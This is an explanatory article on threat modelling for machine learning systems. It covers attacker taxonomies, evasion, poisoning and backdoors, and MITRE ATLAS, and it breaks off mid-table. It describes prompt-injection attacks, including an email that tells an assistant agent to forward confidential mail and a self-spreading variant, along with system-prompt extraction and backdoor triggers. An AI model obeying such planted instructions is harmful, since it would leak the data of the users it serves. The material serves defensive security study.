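# Threat modelling for machine learning systems: attack catalogues and trust boundaries

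## Threat modelling and the parts of a machine learning system

Threat modelling is a structured examination of a system's design to find what an adversary could do to the system, and what its owners should do about it, while changes are still cheap. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software teams, describes it as a shift from thinking about how a product is meant to be used to thinking about how it could be abused. The guide recommends starting at the design stage because adding security later costs more and goes wrong more often.

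Threat modelling predates the current interest in artificial intelligence, and it applies to a machine learning system much as it applies to a website. The main difference is that a machine learning system contains a model, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An adversary might attack the examples, the machinery that learns from them or the resulting model file. Several organisations now publish catalogues of attacks on such systems, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding which entries matter for a particular system.

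Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* points out that "threat modelling machine learning" can mean two things. The phrase can refer to threats to the system, such as theft of the model, or threats from it, such as phishing emails that a criminal uses a model to write. The attack catalogues mainly cover threats to the system.

### The vocabulary

Security people use a few ordinary words in narrow senses, which a farm stall can illustrate. Suppose a farmer leaves eggs and a cash box on a roadside table and relies on customers to pay.

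The cash, the eggs and the goodwill of the regular customers are **assets**, things worth protecting. Microsoft includes both tangible assets, such as machine learning models and training data, and intangible ones, such as customer trust. An **adversary** is somebody who does harm on purpose or intends to. The glossary of CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, lists individuals, groups, organisations and governments as possible adversaries. The farmer probably has to worry only about a dishonest passer-by.

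A **threat** is an event or circumstance that could do harm, such as somebody stealing the box. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the US standards agency NIST, also counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threat, so a gale that overturns the table would be a threat too. Threat modelling for security deals mostly with deliberate threats.

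A **vulnerability** is a weakness that a threat could exploit, such as the box not being fixed to the table. An **attack** is an attempt to exploit it, such as a man picking the box up. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines an attack as an intentional act, so the gale is not an attack. He also gives a second meaning, a method of attacking, which is the sense used in "attack catalogue".

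**Risk** combines how much harm an event would do with how likely it is. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt does damage, and prescribes no formula for combining the three. The simplest choice is to multiply them. If the box holds £40 by evening and the farmer expects one theft every ten weeks, the risk is about £4 a week. A **mitigation** is anything that reduces risk. A bolt through the box makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and emptying the box at noon leaves less to steal. A mitigation can be well worth having even if, like these, it doesn't stop every thief.

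People use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest, especially "threat". NIST's glossary entry for *threat* collects more than twenty definitions from the agency's own and related publications. Most differ by a few words, but one equates a threat with the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is closer to the usual meaning of risk. According to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, some security communities also use the word for the person behind the attack.

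### Four questions

Most current threat modelling follows four questions. Adam Shostack worked on their wording between 2006 and 2014 and defends it almost word by word in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

Teams usually answer *What are we working on?* with a drawing. Shostack resists the variant "What are we building?" because it invites a team to revisit everything it has already finished, where changes cost most. *What can go wrong?* is deliberately loose, so that an executive and a programmer can each answer in their own terms without first arguing about what counts as a threat.

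A team can answer *What are we going to do about it?* in four ways: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The farmer could bolt the box down, stop taking cash, put up with the odd theft or buy insurance. Shostack treats the repair itself as ordinary engineering work that belongs on the team's to-do list. He thinks people who count it as part of threat modelling come to believe that threat modelling is slow.

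The question *Did we do a good job?* covers both the effectiveness and the efficiency of the work. Some of Shostack's colleagues changed "good" to "good enough" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, with organisations that are just starting in mind. Shostack agrees that the change can help, but objects that "good enough" is hard to define and that it draws attention away from longer-term signs of success, such as fewer incident reports.

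### Data-flow diagrams

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram. It has four basic elements, which Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, explain in everyday terms:

- A **process** is running code that transforms data, such as a web server.
- A **data store** is anything that keeps data, such as a file or a database.
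- An **external entity** is a person, or a piece of code, outside the team's control.
- A **data flow** is the movement of data between any of the others.

Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* gives users and other companies' programming interfaces as examples of external entities. Even a loyal employee at a keyboard is an external entity, because the team that writes the software does not control what she types.

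Data flow diagram notation dates from the 1970s. In *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0*, from Shostack + Friends Blog, a rounded rectangle stands for a process, parallel lines for a data store, a plain rectangle for an external entity and an arrow for a data flow. Other styles use different shapes. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024) notes that there is no standard specification, but that all the styles share the same four groups of elements. Security analysts later added a fifth element, the trust boundary, which is a line between parts that different parties control or that deserve different degrees of trust.

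Data-flow diagrams suit machine learning well because so much of what a model does depends on which data reached it and from where. A team can do without one, though, and Shostack accepts state machines, message sequences or a whiteboard sketch, provided the picture helps people agree on what they are working on.

### The parts that ordinary software lacks

A machine learning system contains plenty of ordinary software: web servers, databases, login checks. Four further parts come with the model.

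**Training data** is the set of examples the model learns from. In many systems each example has a **label**, the answer the model should give. The **training job** is the program that reads the examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. The **model file** stores those numbers. The **prediction service** loads the file and applies the model to new cases, usually at the request of another program.

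No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter on securing AI systems, traces one such system from end to end. An ingestion service collects training images from outside sources. Engineers load the images into a notebook, an interactive document that runs code, and train the model there. They save the model as a single file, and a deployment step packages the file with its code. The file moves from the notebook's environment to a separate live environment, where a web server loads the model and answers users' requests.

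How examples get into the training data is a design decision, but it is easy to overlook in a drawing that starts at the model. A sketch on Shostack + Friends Blog shows Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users, with no data quality check between Twitter and the model. Shostack doubts that the sketch matches how Microsoft updated Tay, but he drew it to show the missing check.

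Applications of **language models**, which produce text in response to text, have some parts of their own. The text that a program sends to the model is the **prompt**, and the **context window** is the most text that the model can take into account at once. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool that drafts threat models using a language model. Its design shows what typically goes into a prompt: a system prompt, which the tool's makers write in advance, a user prompt, which the user supplies, and documents that the tool looks up.

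This lookup is called **retrieval**. The tool turns the request into a list of numbers, compares it with a similar list for each stored document, and passes the closest matches to the model. Too many matches can obscure important details, and text beyond the model's limit may be cut off.

**Memory** is text that an application saves in one session and adds to the prompt in a later one. **Tools** are functions that the application runs when the model's output calls for them, such as searching a calendar or sending a message. A language model with tools is an **agent**, so its output can trigger actions as well as display text.

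### Example A: a card-fraud classifier

The first example is an imaginary bank's model that approves or declines card payments. The bank owns every part of it and retrains it on past transactions.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Merchant | Scoring service | Details of a payment, such as amount, time, place and device |
| A2 | Scoring service | Merchant | "Approve" or "decline" only |
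| A3 | Scoring service | Transaction store | The payment and the decision |
| A4 | Cardholders | Transaction store | Reports of fraud, which the bank uses as labels |
| A5 | Data vendor | Transaction store | Bought data on the reputation of devices |
| A6 | Transaction store | Training job | Past payments with their labels |
| A7 | Training job | Model store | A newly trained model file |
| A8 | Model store | Scoring service | The model file that the service will use |

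The scoring service is the prediction service of this system. Merchants, cardholders and the data vendor are external entities. The scoring service and the training job are processes, and the transaction store and the model store are data stores. Inside the bank, the model produces a score, the estimated probability of fraud, which the merchant never sees.

Each payment arrives through A1 and gets a decision within moments. It also goes into the transaction store through A3, and at the next retraining it becomes a training example for the new model, labelled as fraud if the cardholder has complained by then. The assets here include the customers' records, the model file and, least visibly, the correctness of the decisions.

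### Example B: an email assistant

The second example is an agent that an imaginary company gives its staff. The agent reads a mailbox, keeps notes and can send mail. The company pays another firm for access to a **hosted model**, which runs on that firm's computers, and trains no model of its own.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Employee | Assistant program | A request |
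| B2 | Outside senders | Mailbox | Incoming mail |
| B3 | Mailbox | Assistant program | Messages that bear on the request |
| B4 | Assistant program | Hosted model | The prompt |
| B5 | Hosted model | Assistant program | Text and tool calls |
| B6 | Assistant program | Outside recipients | Outgoing mail |
| B7 | Assistant program | Memory | Notes to keep |
| B8 | Memory | Assistant program | Notes from earlier sessions |
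| B9 | Assistant program | Employee | The answer |

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to tell a supplier which delivery date suits the company (B1). The assistant program fetches the supplier's recent messages (B3) and any notes about that supplier (B8). It combines these with the company's standing instructions and the employee's request, and sends everything to the model as one prompt (B4). The model returns a draft and a tool call to send it (B5). The program sends the mail (B6), saves a note that the supplier prefers mornings (B7) and reports back to the employee (B9). Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send it a message (B2) at any time, independently of this sequence.

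The assistant program is the only process the company runs in this system, and the mailbox and the memory are its data stores. The hosted model is an external entity on the company's diagram, even though it does most of the reasoning. The model cannot send mail itself. It can only return a request as text, and the program determines whether to carry it out.

### More entries than a team can check

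The catalogues are larger than the two drawings, which have seventeen arrows between them. MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, is the most detailed list of what adversaries do to AI systems. Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques in it. By September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), it held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of techniques. An independent guide, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), lists 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for the February 2026 edition, or 140 entries in all.

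A team cannot give 140 entries serious thought in an ordinary working session. Microsoft suggests reserving at least two hours, the first mainly for agreeing on what the system is and the second for discussing threats and mitigations. The second hour allows about 26 seconds per entry, including the time needed to work out which of the eight or nine flows it might affect.

Much of the list will be irrelevant to any one team. NIST observes that an organisation without a database runs no risk from SQL injection, an attack that slips commands to a database through its input. No Starch Press notes that a small start-up building on somebody else's model faces different threats from a multinational that sells AI products to demanding clients. An entry about tampering with a company's training job does not apply to the email assistant, because the company has no training job. The card-fraud classifier's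 model takes in amounts and places and cannot follow instructions, so an entry about instructions hidden in a message does not apply to it.

It is harder to say whether the bank should worry about entries that concern the training job when the attacker is a dishonest merchant who touches only A1 and A2. The merchant has no account on the training machine and may not know it exists, but the merchant's payments reach it through A3 and A6. The bank can see this only by following the arrows on its own diagram.

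## Attacker goals, knowledge and capabilities

The dishonest merchant wants fraudulent payments approved. He knows nothing about how the bank's model works internally, and he can change only the payments he submits. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, similarly describe attackers by what they want, know and can change, and by whether they attack while the model is learning or once it is in use. Much of the vocabulary in today's attack catalogues comes from this research.

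### Three axes from 2006

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed an early general scheme. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. They sorted attacks on such a learner along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes what the model learns by influencing its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weak spots in the finished model, for instance by probing it.
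- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a handful. An indiscriminate attacker is content with any success in a broad class. Most attacks fall somewhere between these two ends.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as harmless ones. An availability attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the system becomes useless.

If a merchant manipulates a bank's training data so that its next model approves fraud at his own shop, the attack is causative, targeted and against integrity. It is still causative, but indiscriminate and against availability, if he corrupts the data so badly that the bank declines honest customers everywhere and has to switch the model off.

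Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the defender uses, as is standard practice in security. This knowledge can reduce the probing an attacker needs to do. If a system answers "Request denied", an attacker can map which inputs get through. An attacker with some idea of the kind of model behind the answers may need only a few well-chosen probes, while one without it may need a number proportional to the size of the input space. In a later paper, *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues worked out how the class of an attack affects the costs of attacker and defender.

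The 2006 grid has columns for integrity and availability but none for theft of information, which later became a large part of the field.

### The NIST taxonomy

The current reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST in March as AI 100-2 E2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

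The report treats predictive and generative systems separately. Predictive systems, such as the card-fraud classifier, sort or score things, while generative systems, such as the email assistant, produce text, images or other content. Attackers of predictive systems may aim to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, which here covers secrets about the model as well as about the people in its training data. For generative systems, the report adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

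Attackers' capabilities also differ between predictive and generative systems. An attacker of a predictive system may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs that the finished model judges. They may also have query access, which lets them submit inputs and see the answers. The report lists "label limit" as a sixth capability, but it is a restriction because it means the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples. An attacker of a generative system may also have resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read, as anyone who can send mail to the email assistant's mailbox does.

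### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. It takes place after training, and the attacker needs control over the input. Researchers usually write it as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

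Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. In image research ε is typically so small that a person would not notice the difference.

Suppose the bank's model uses three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the amount *a*, the distance *d* from the cardholder's home and the familiarity *m* of the device. The score is

s = 3a + 2d − m − 2,

and the bank declines a payment when s is above zero. The merchant submits a fraudulent payment with a = 0.8, d = 0.6 and m = 0.4. Its score is 2.4 + 1.2 − 0.4 − 2 = 1.2, so the bank declines it.

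Suppose the merchant can change each feature by at most ε. The correct label is "fraud", so the loss rises as the score falls. His best move is to lower *a* and *d* and raise *m*, each by the full ε, which reduces the score by 3ε + 2ε + ε = 6ε. With ε = 0.25, the features become 0.55, 0.35 and 0.65, the score drops to −0.3, and the bank approves the payment. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the estimated chance of fraud falls from 77% to 43%. With ε = 0.1, the score is still 0.6 and the attack fails. No permitted change works when ε is below the break-even point of 1.2 / 6 = 0.2.

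This model is simple enough to attack by hand. For a neural network, attackers compute the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each part of the input changes. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction the gradient indicates. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the input back within the limit ε whenever a step exceeds it.

Outside images, an attack that works mathematically can be impossible to carry out. Vassilev and colleagues review work by two groups who found that image-style attacks on security data such as network traffic produced impossible examples, because the optimisation ignores rules that real traffic must obey. Payments have rules too, and if the merchant reduces the amount, he steals less.

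### White-box and black-box knowledge

In a **white-box** attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. The merchant in the worked example came close, since he knew the weights 3, 2 and −1. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge but may be able to send queries. **Gray-box** attacks fall between the two, and the attacker might know the model's design but not its weights.

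In black-box evasion, an attacker who can see the system's scores can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If the system returns only a decision, he can start from an input that already gets the answer he wants and move it along the decision boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the result on the real system, which it often fools. Some versions of this method don't query the real system at all.

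The bank sends merchants only "approve" or "decline" (A2), so an outsider faces the decision-only version. Each query would be an attempted payment, and several hundred unusual payments from one shop would probably attract attention.

Knowledge is separate from capability. An employee with read access to the bank's model store has white-box knowledge of a model even if she cannot alter it.

### Poisoning and backdoors

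**Poisoning** means altering training data, or other stored data that a model relies on, to change the model's later behaviour. The NIST report's glossary limits the term to the training stage, but the report also describes "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker plants documents for a language model to retrieve. To poison data, an attacker must be able to add or change some of it. Model poisoning requires control of the model's parameters, which a supplier of ready-made models would have.

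In an early example of poisoning, attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. After a spam filter learnt from these messages, it began to reject legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it leaves general accuracy almost unchanged.

An attacker who can also choose the labels can easily poison the model by adding examples with wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning assumes that someone else supplies the labels. This assumption holds for the bank, whose labels come from cardholders' reports (A4). The merchant might still cause wrong labels indirectly, by making fraudulent charges so small that cardholders overlook them.

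Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, but they list real cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the family. Both systems kept learning from new material after release, as the bank's model does.

A **backdoor** attack is a form of poisoning that teaches the model to respond to a hidden trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker usually needs to control training data to plant the backdoor and a later input to trigger it. An attacker who controls the training code could use that to plant the backdoor instead.

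### Attacks that extract information

**Membership inference** determines whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful by itself, for example if everyone in the data took part in a study of a rare disease. The simplest method uses the model's loss on that record. Training reduces the loss on the examples the model sees, so a record with an unusually low loss was probably one of them. If the average loss on training examples is 0.3 and the loss on one patient's record is 0.1, the attacker guesses that her record was included. The attacker needs the record and query access to the model. Confidence scores help, but some versions of the attack need only the model's predicted labels.

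**Model inversion** recovers features of the training data from the model's answers. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who uses a person's name and access to a facial recognition service to recover a recognisable picture of that person. The output resembles the training images for a class without reproducing any one of them. One method for recovering an actual training record uses the model's internal numbers, and another assumes that the attacker already has information about every other training record.

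**Model extraction** means copying a model's behaviour by querying it. Suppose the bank returned the score with each decision, and the merchant knew that the score was a constant plus a weighted sum of three features. He could find the constant and the three weights with four payments. A payment with all three features at zero scores −2, which is the constant. Raising only the amount to 1 gives a score of 1, so the weight on the amount is 3. Two more payments, each raising only one of the other features to 1, give the remaining weights.

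Larger models are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a functionally equivalent model can be computationally prohibitive. However, one team recovered a layer of a commercial language model through its public interface. Extraction matters partly because an attacker with a good copy can use it to prepare white-box attacks.

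### Prompt injection

**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user who types the text, so query access is enough. The attacker may want output that the model's owner has forbidden (a jailbreak) or the hidden system prompt. In one experiment, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain models and datasets.

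In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker places the text in other content that the model reads. The attacker needs resource control but never has to use the application, and the user is often the victim. For example, a supplier could send the email assistant a message (B2) with instructions to forward confidential mail. When an employee later asks about deliveries, the program fetches that message (B3) and places it in the prompt (B4). Researchers have described a self-spreading version that also includes instructions to send copies to everyone in the contact list. These attacks are possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

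| Attack | Stage | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Control of an input; queries or inside knowledge help | A wrong answer for that input |
| Data poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Changed behaviour after training |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Control of training data (or code) and of a later input | A wrong answer whenever the trigger appears |
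| Membership inference | Use | Queries and a candidate record | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | Use | Queries; some stronger relatives need the model itself | Features of the training data |
| Model extraction | Use | Queries | A copy of the model, or details of it |
| Direct prompt injection | Use | Queries, as the user | Forbidden output or hidden text |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Control of content that the model will read | Influence over answers and tool calls |

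### Other ways to sort attacks

The NIST classification is thorough but repetitive. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, points out that NIST gives model poisoning three different identifiers, and that "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks in terms of different goals. The guide's own list sorts attacks by technique into eleven types, one of which, prompt injection, covers six NIST identifiers. The list is easier to remember, but its prompt injection type combines direct and indirect injection, which require different access.

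The Japanese guide also includes code injection, which has no entry in the NIST taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave conventional attacks, such as those on the platform that runs a model, to conventional security taxonomies, so a team that worked only from the NIST report would miss them.

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) covers accidents as well as attacks. Intentional failures are caused by an active adversary. Unintentional failures occur when a system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives distributional shift as an example of an unintentional failure. This would happen at the bank if customers changed their shopping habits and the model began to decline their purchases.

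The Microsoft taxonomy has eleven intentional failure modes. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) argues that they are best understood as candidate entries for the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of flaws in design and code, because they describe general kinds of failure. This would make them closer to weaknesses than to steps in an attack.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

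In security engineering, a threat model is the result of examining a whole system, but in machine learning research the term usually means a set of assumptions about one attacker and one model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the "standard" version, in which a network counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of test inputs correctly after an attacker has modified them. It questions how well this version applies to real deployments, where attackers have other methods available.

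A research threat model for the bank might assume an attacker who knows the weights, can change each feature of a payment by at most 0.1, and wants fraudulent payments approved. Other researchers can test a defence against exactly that attacker. An engineer's threat model of the same bank would cover all eight flows, including threats such as theft of the model file and false reports from cardholders.

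Readers can mistake a threat model for a single attack for one that covers a whole system. Suppose a vendor tells the bank that its model is "robust under a white-box threat model". A security manager could easily conclude that the vendor has considered everything an insider might do. The vendor may have shown only that an attacker who knows the weights and makes small changes to a payment usually fails, without testing whether the same person could corrupt the training data. The opposite mistake is to write "evasion: mitigated" in a system-wide analysis without specifying the size of the change or the attacker's access, so that nobody can check the claim.

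Breier and colleagues argue for the engineering sense. They complain that people in machine learning try to lower risk almost exclusively by building more robust models, and they suggest more ordinary questions, such as whether the training data came from trustworthy sources and who can modify the stored model. Yet they also mix the two senses when they credit Barreno and colleagues with the first ideas on "threat modelling for ML", because the 2006 scheme classifies attacks on a learner and does not examine a whole organisation.

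### Whether the assumptions are realistic

In 2023 Giovanni Apruzzese and five co-authors from universities and industry published *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

In one case study, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. The detector combined several models that examined an image of each page, and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the examples showed signs of optimisation.

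This is good evidence that attackers use low-effort evasion, but weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated evasion, because the sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. The analysts would never have seen an attack that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence.

Other real cases also involve simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some with masks and some with pictures or videos of other people. A man in New Jersey used wigs to pass ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues examined the gap between research and practice with help from a community of people who run machine learning systems professionally.

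*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same objection to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients and have no ordinary way to query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. The paper considers blind changes, made without knowledge of the model, to be the most practical attack. This argument also suits the paper's own proposal, which avoids the expense of a dedicated defence.

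Defenders of the research tradition have two replies. One is that an attacker can still search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real adversary might try random changes and keep the best, otherwise proceeding much as in a gradient attack. This behaviour is assumed rather than observed. The paper also notes that the gradient is effective at identifying the parts of the input that matter, so random search would presumably be less efficient.

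The other reply is that worst-case assumptions set a bound. If an attacker who knows everything cannot succeed with changes up to ε, no attacker who knows less can either. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio and colleagues make a similar case. They concede that attackers will not usually know the training data, but present their result as a worst-case analysis and add that an attacker could substitute similar data. Tests against weaker attacks have been unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and circumvented seven, which had made gradients hard to use without making the models robust.

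That record is a strong reason to test defences against a well-informed attacker, but a much weaker reason to expect such attackers at the bank. The bound also covers only the changes that the researcher allowed. In the worked example, no change below 0.2 per feature gets the fraudulent payment approved, even if the attacker knows every weight. But the merchant can make larger changes. Without knowing what a gradient is, he can split the purchase and submit a payment with the amount at 0.3 instead of 0.8 and the other features unchanged. The score falls to −0.3 and the bank approves the payment.

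## How MITRE ATLAS organises tactics and techniques

The merchant who splits a purchase and tries again fits the MITRE ATLAS entry Manual Modification, which covers adversaries who alter an input by hand, often by trial and error, until the model gets it wrong. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file for July 2026, labels this entry "Realized", meaning that real attackers have done it. It gives a lower label to neighbouring entries, which cover attacks that need a gradient, many queries or a substitute model. These labels agree with what Apruzzese and colleagues found in their study of phishing pages.

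ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Its layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both sort attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. A **tactic** is the attacker's immediate purpose at one step of an attack, such as gaining initial access. A **technique** is a way of achieving that purpose, such as logging in with a stolen password. MITRE publishes the ATLAS data file openly, so anyone can check claims about its contents.

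### The sixteen tactics

The file lists sixteen tactics. The four stages in this table are only an aid to memory and do not come from MITRE.

| Stage | Tactic | What the adversary is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance | Find out how and where the target uses AI |
| Preparing | Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack will need |
| Preparing | AI Attack Staging | Adapt the attack to one particular model |
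| Getting in | AI Model Access | Reach the model, directly or through a product |
| Getting in | Initial Access | Gain a first foothold in the system |
| Getting in | Execution | Run malicious code |
| Staying and spreading | Persistence | Keep the foothold after restarts and password changes |
| Staying and spreading | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Staying and spreading | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection |
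| Staying and spreading | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Staying and spreading | Discovery | Learn what the system contains |
| Staying and spreading | Lateral Movement | Move to other parts of the system |
| Staying and spreading | Command and Control | Send orders to the parts already compromised |
| Finishing | Collection | Gather models, data and other useful files |
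| Finishing | Exfiltration | Get them out |
| Finishing | Impact | Disrupt, corrupt or destroy systems and data |

Few attacks need all sixteen tactics. The merchant, for example, reaches the model through his card terminal, tailors a payment to it and collects the money. He doesn't need to steal a password or move through the bank's network.

A technique can serve more than one tactic. Fooling a model counts as Defense Evasion when it gets malware past a detector, and as Initial Access when it lets an impostor with a faked face pass a login check.

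### What comes from ATT&CK and what ATLAS adds

MITRE links fourteen of the tactics to tactics in ATT&CK and has adapted them to machine learning. Persistence, for example, usually means a hidden program or account that survives a restart, but MITRE also mentions poisoned training data and manipulated models. If an intruder corrupts records in the bank's transaction store, the next model will still be trained on them even after the bank discovers the break-in and changes every password.

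AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no ATT&CK reference. AI Model Access is useful because an attacker can harm a model without breaking into anything. Four techniques describe different degrees of access:

- **AI-Enabled Product or Service.** The attacker uses a product that has a model inside it, as the merchant does.
- **AI Model Inference API Access.** The attacker sends inputs to the model through a programming interface.
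- **Physical Environment Access.** The attacker changes what a camera or other sensor records. The man who wore wigs to pass ID.me's face checks did something like this.
- **Full AI Model Access.** The attacker has white-box knowledge, like an employee who can read the bank's model store.

ATLAS treats access as a step the attacker has to take, which a defender can therefore try to prevent, whereas the research taxonomies mostly treat it as an assumption about the attacker.

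AI Attack Staging covers preparation for attacking a specific model. The merchant could train a substitute model on his own past payments, test a thousand fraudulent payments on it and submit only the most promising one, so the bank would see a single unremarkable payment. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. Resource Development also happens largely out of the defender's sight, but it covers more general resources, such as rented servers and false accounts.

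Individual techniques overlap with ATT&CK much less than the tactics do. Of the 143 entries numbered up to AML.T0090 (77 techniques and 66 sub-techniques), only 27 refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. These include phishing but not prompt injection. Entries without a reference may still resemble something in ATT&CK, since even Reverse Shell, a common way to control a hijacked computer, has no reference.

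ATT&CK is also far larger than ATLAS. MITRE counted 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its October 2026 edition for company networks, along with records of 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns. The bank still needs the older catalogue for its web servers and staff accounts, since ATLAS repeats only a small part of it.

ATLAS's references to ATT&CK can become outdated. In April 2026 MITRE divided ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, for attackers who hide, and Defense Impairment, for attackers who disable security tools or tamper with logs. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005. Three months later ATLAS still listed Defense Evasion with a reference to TA0005, which now leads to only one of the two tactics that replaced Defense Evasion. ATLAS's example of an attacker switching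 off an agent's security settings would probably belong under the other, Defense Impairment.

### One entry, field by field

The entry for indirect prompt injection contains these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051.001 |
| Name | Indirect |
| Description | An adversary injects prompts through a separate channel, such as text from a database or website |
| Created | 25 October 2023 |
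| Last modified | 27 May 2026 |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| Maturity | Demonstrated |
| ATT&CK reference | None |

The identifier AML.T0051.001 has three parts. "AML" marks an ATLAS entry, "T0051" is the parent technique, LLM Prompt Injection, and "001" is the sub-technique. The parent has two other sub-techniques, Direct and Triggered. In Triggered injection, the hidden instructions take effect only after an event, such as an incoming email that activates an agent.

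Identifiers are safer to cite than names. AML.T0020 is now called Training Data Poisoning, but a link elsewhere in the same file still uses the name Poison Training Data. The numbers can't be used to count the techniques in the catalogue, however, because fourteen of those from 0000 to 0090 have no technique.

The platforms field lists the kinds of system a technique applies to. These include Predictive AI, Generative AI, and Agentic AI, which covers systems such as the email assistant. Another platform, Enterprise, covers ordinary company computing, so Valid Accounts, which is about stolen or misused logins, lists only Enterprise. Many entries list several platforms.

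ATLAS stores mitigations and case studies as separate entries, not in the technique's own record, and the technique's page on the website brings the related material together. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) records that technique pages began to show examples from case studies that month. MITRE also publishes the data in formats for security software, including one for a tool that lets a team annotate the whole matrix of tactics and techniques.

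### The maturity labels

MITRE ATLAS introduced the maturity field in September 2025 to record how much evidence there is for a technique's use. There are three levels:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked against a realistic system, for example in an exercise where a friendly team plays the attacker.
- **Realized** means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

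Of the 143 entries numbered up to AML.T0090, 15 are Feasible, 71 are Demonstrated and 57 are Realized. The proportions vary a good deal by platform.

| Platforms listed | Entries | Realized |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise only | 38 | 20 |
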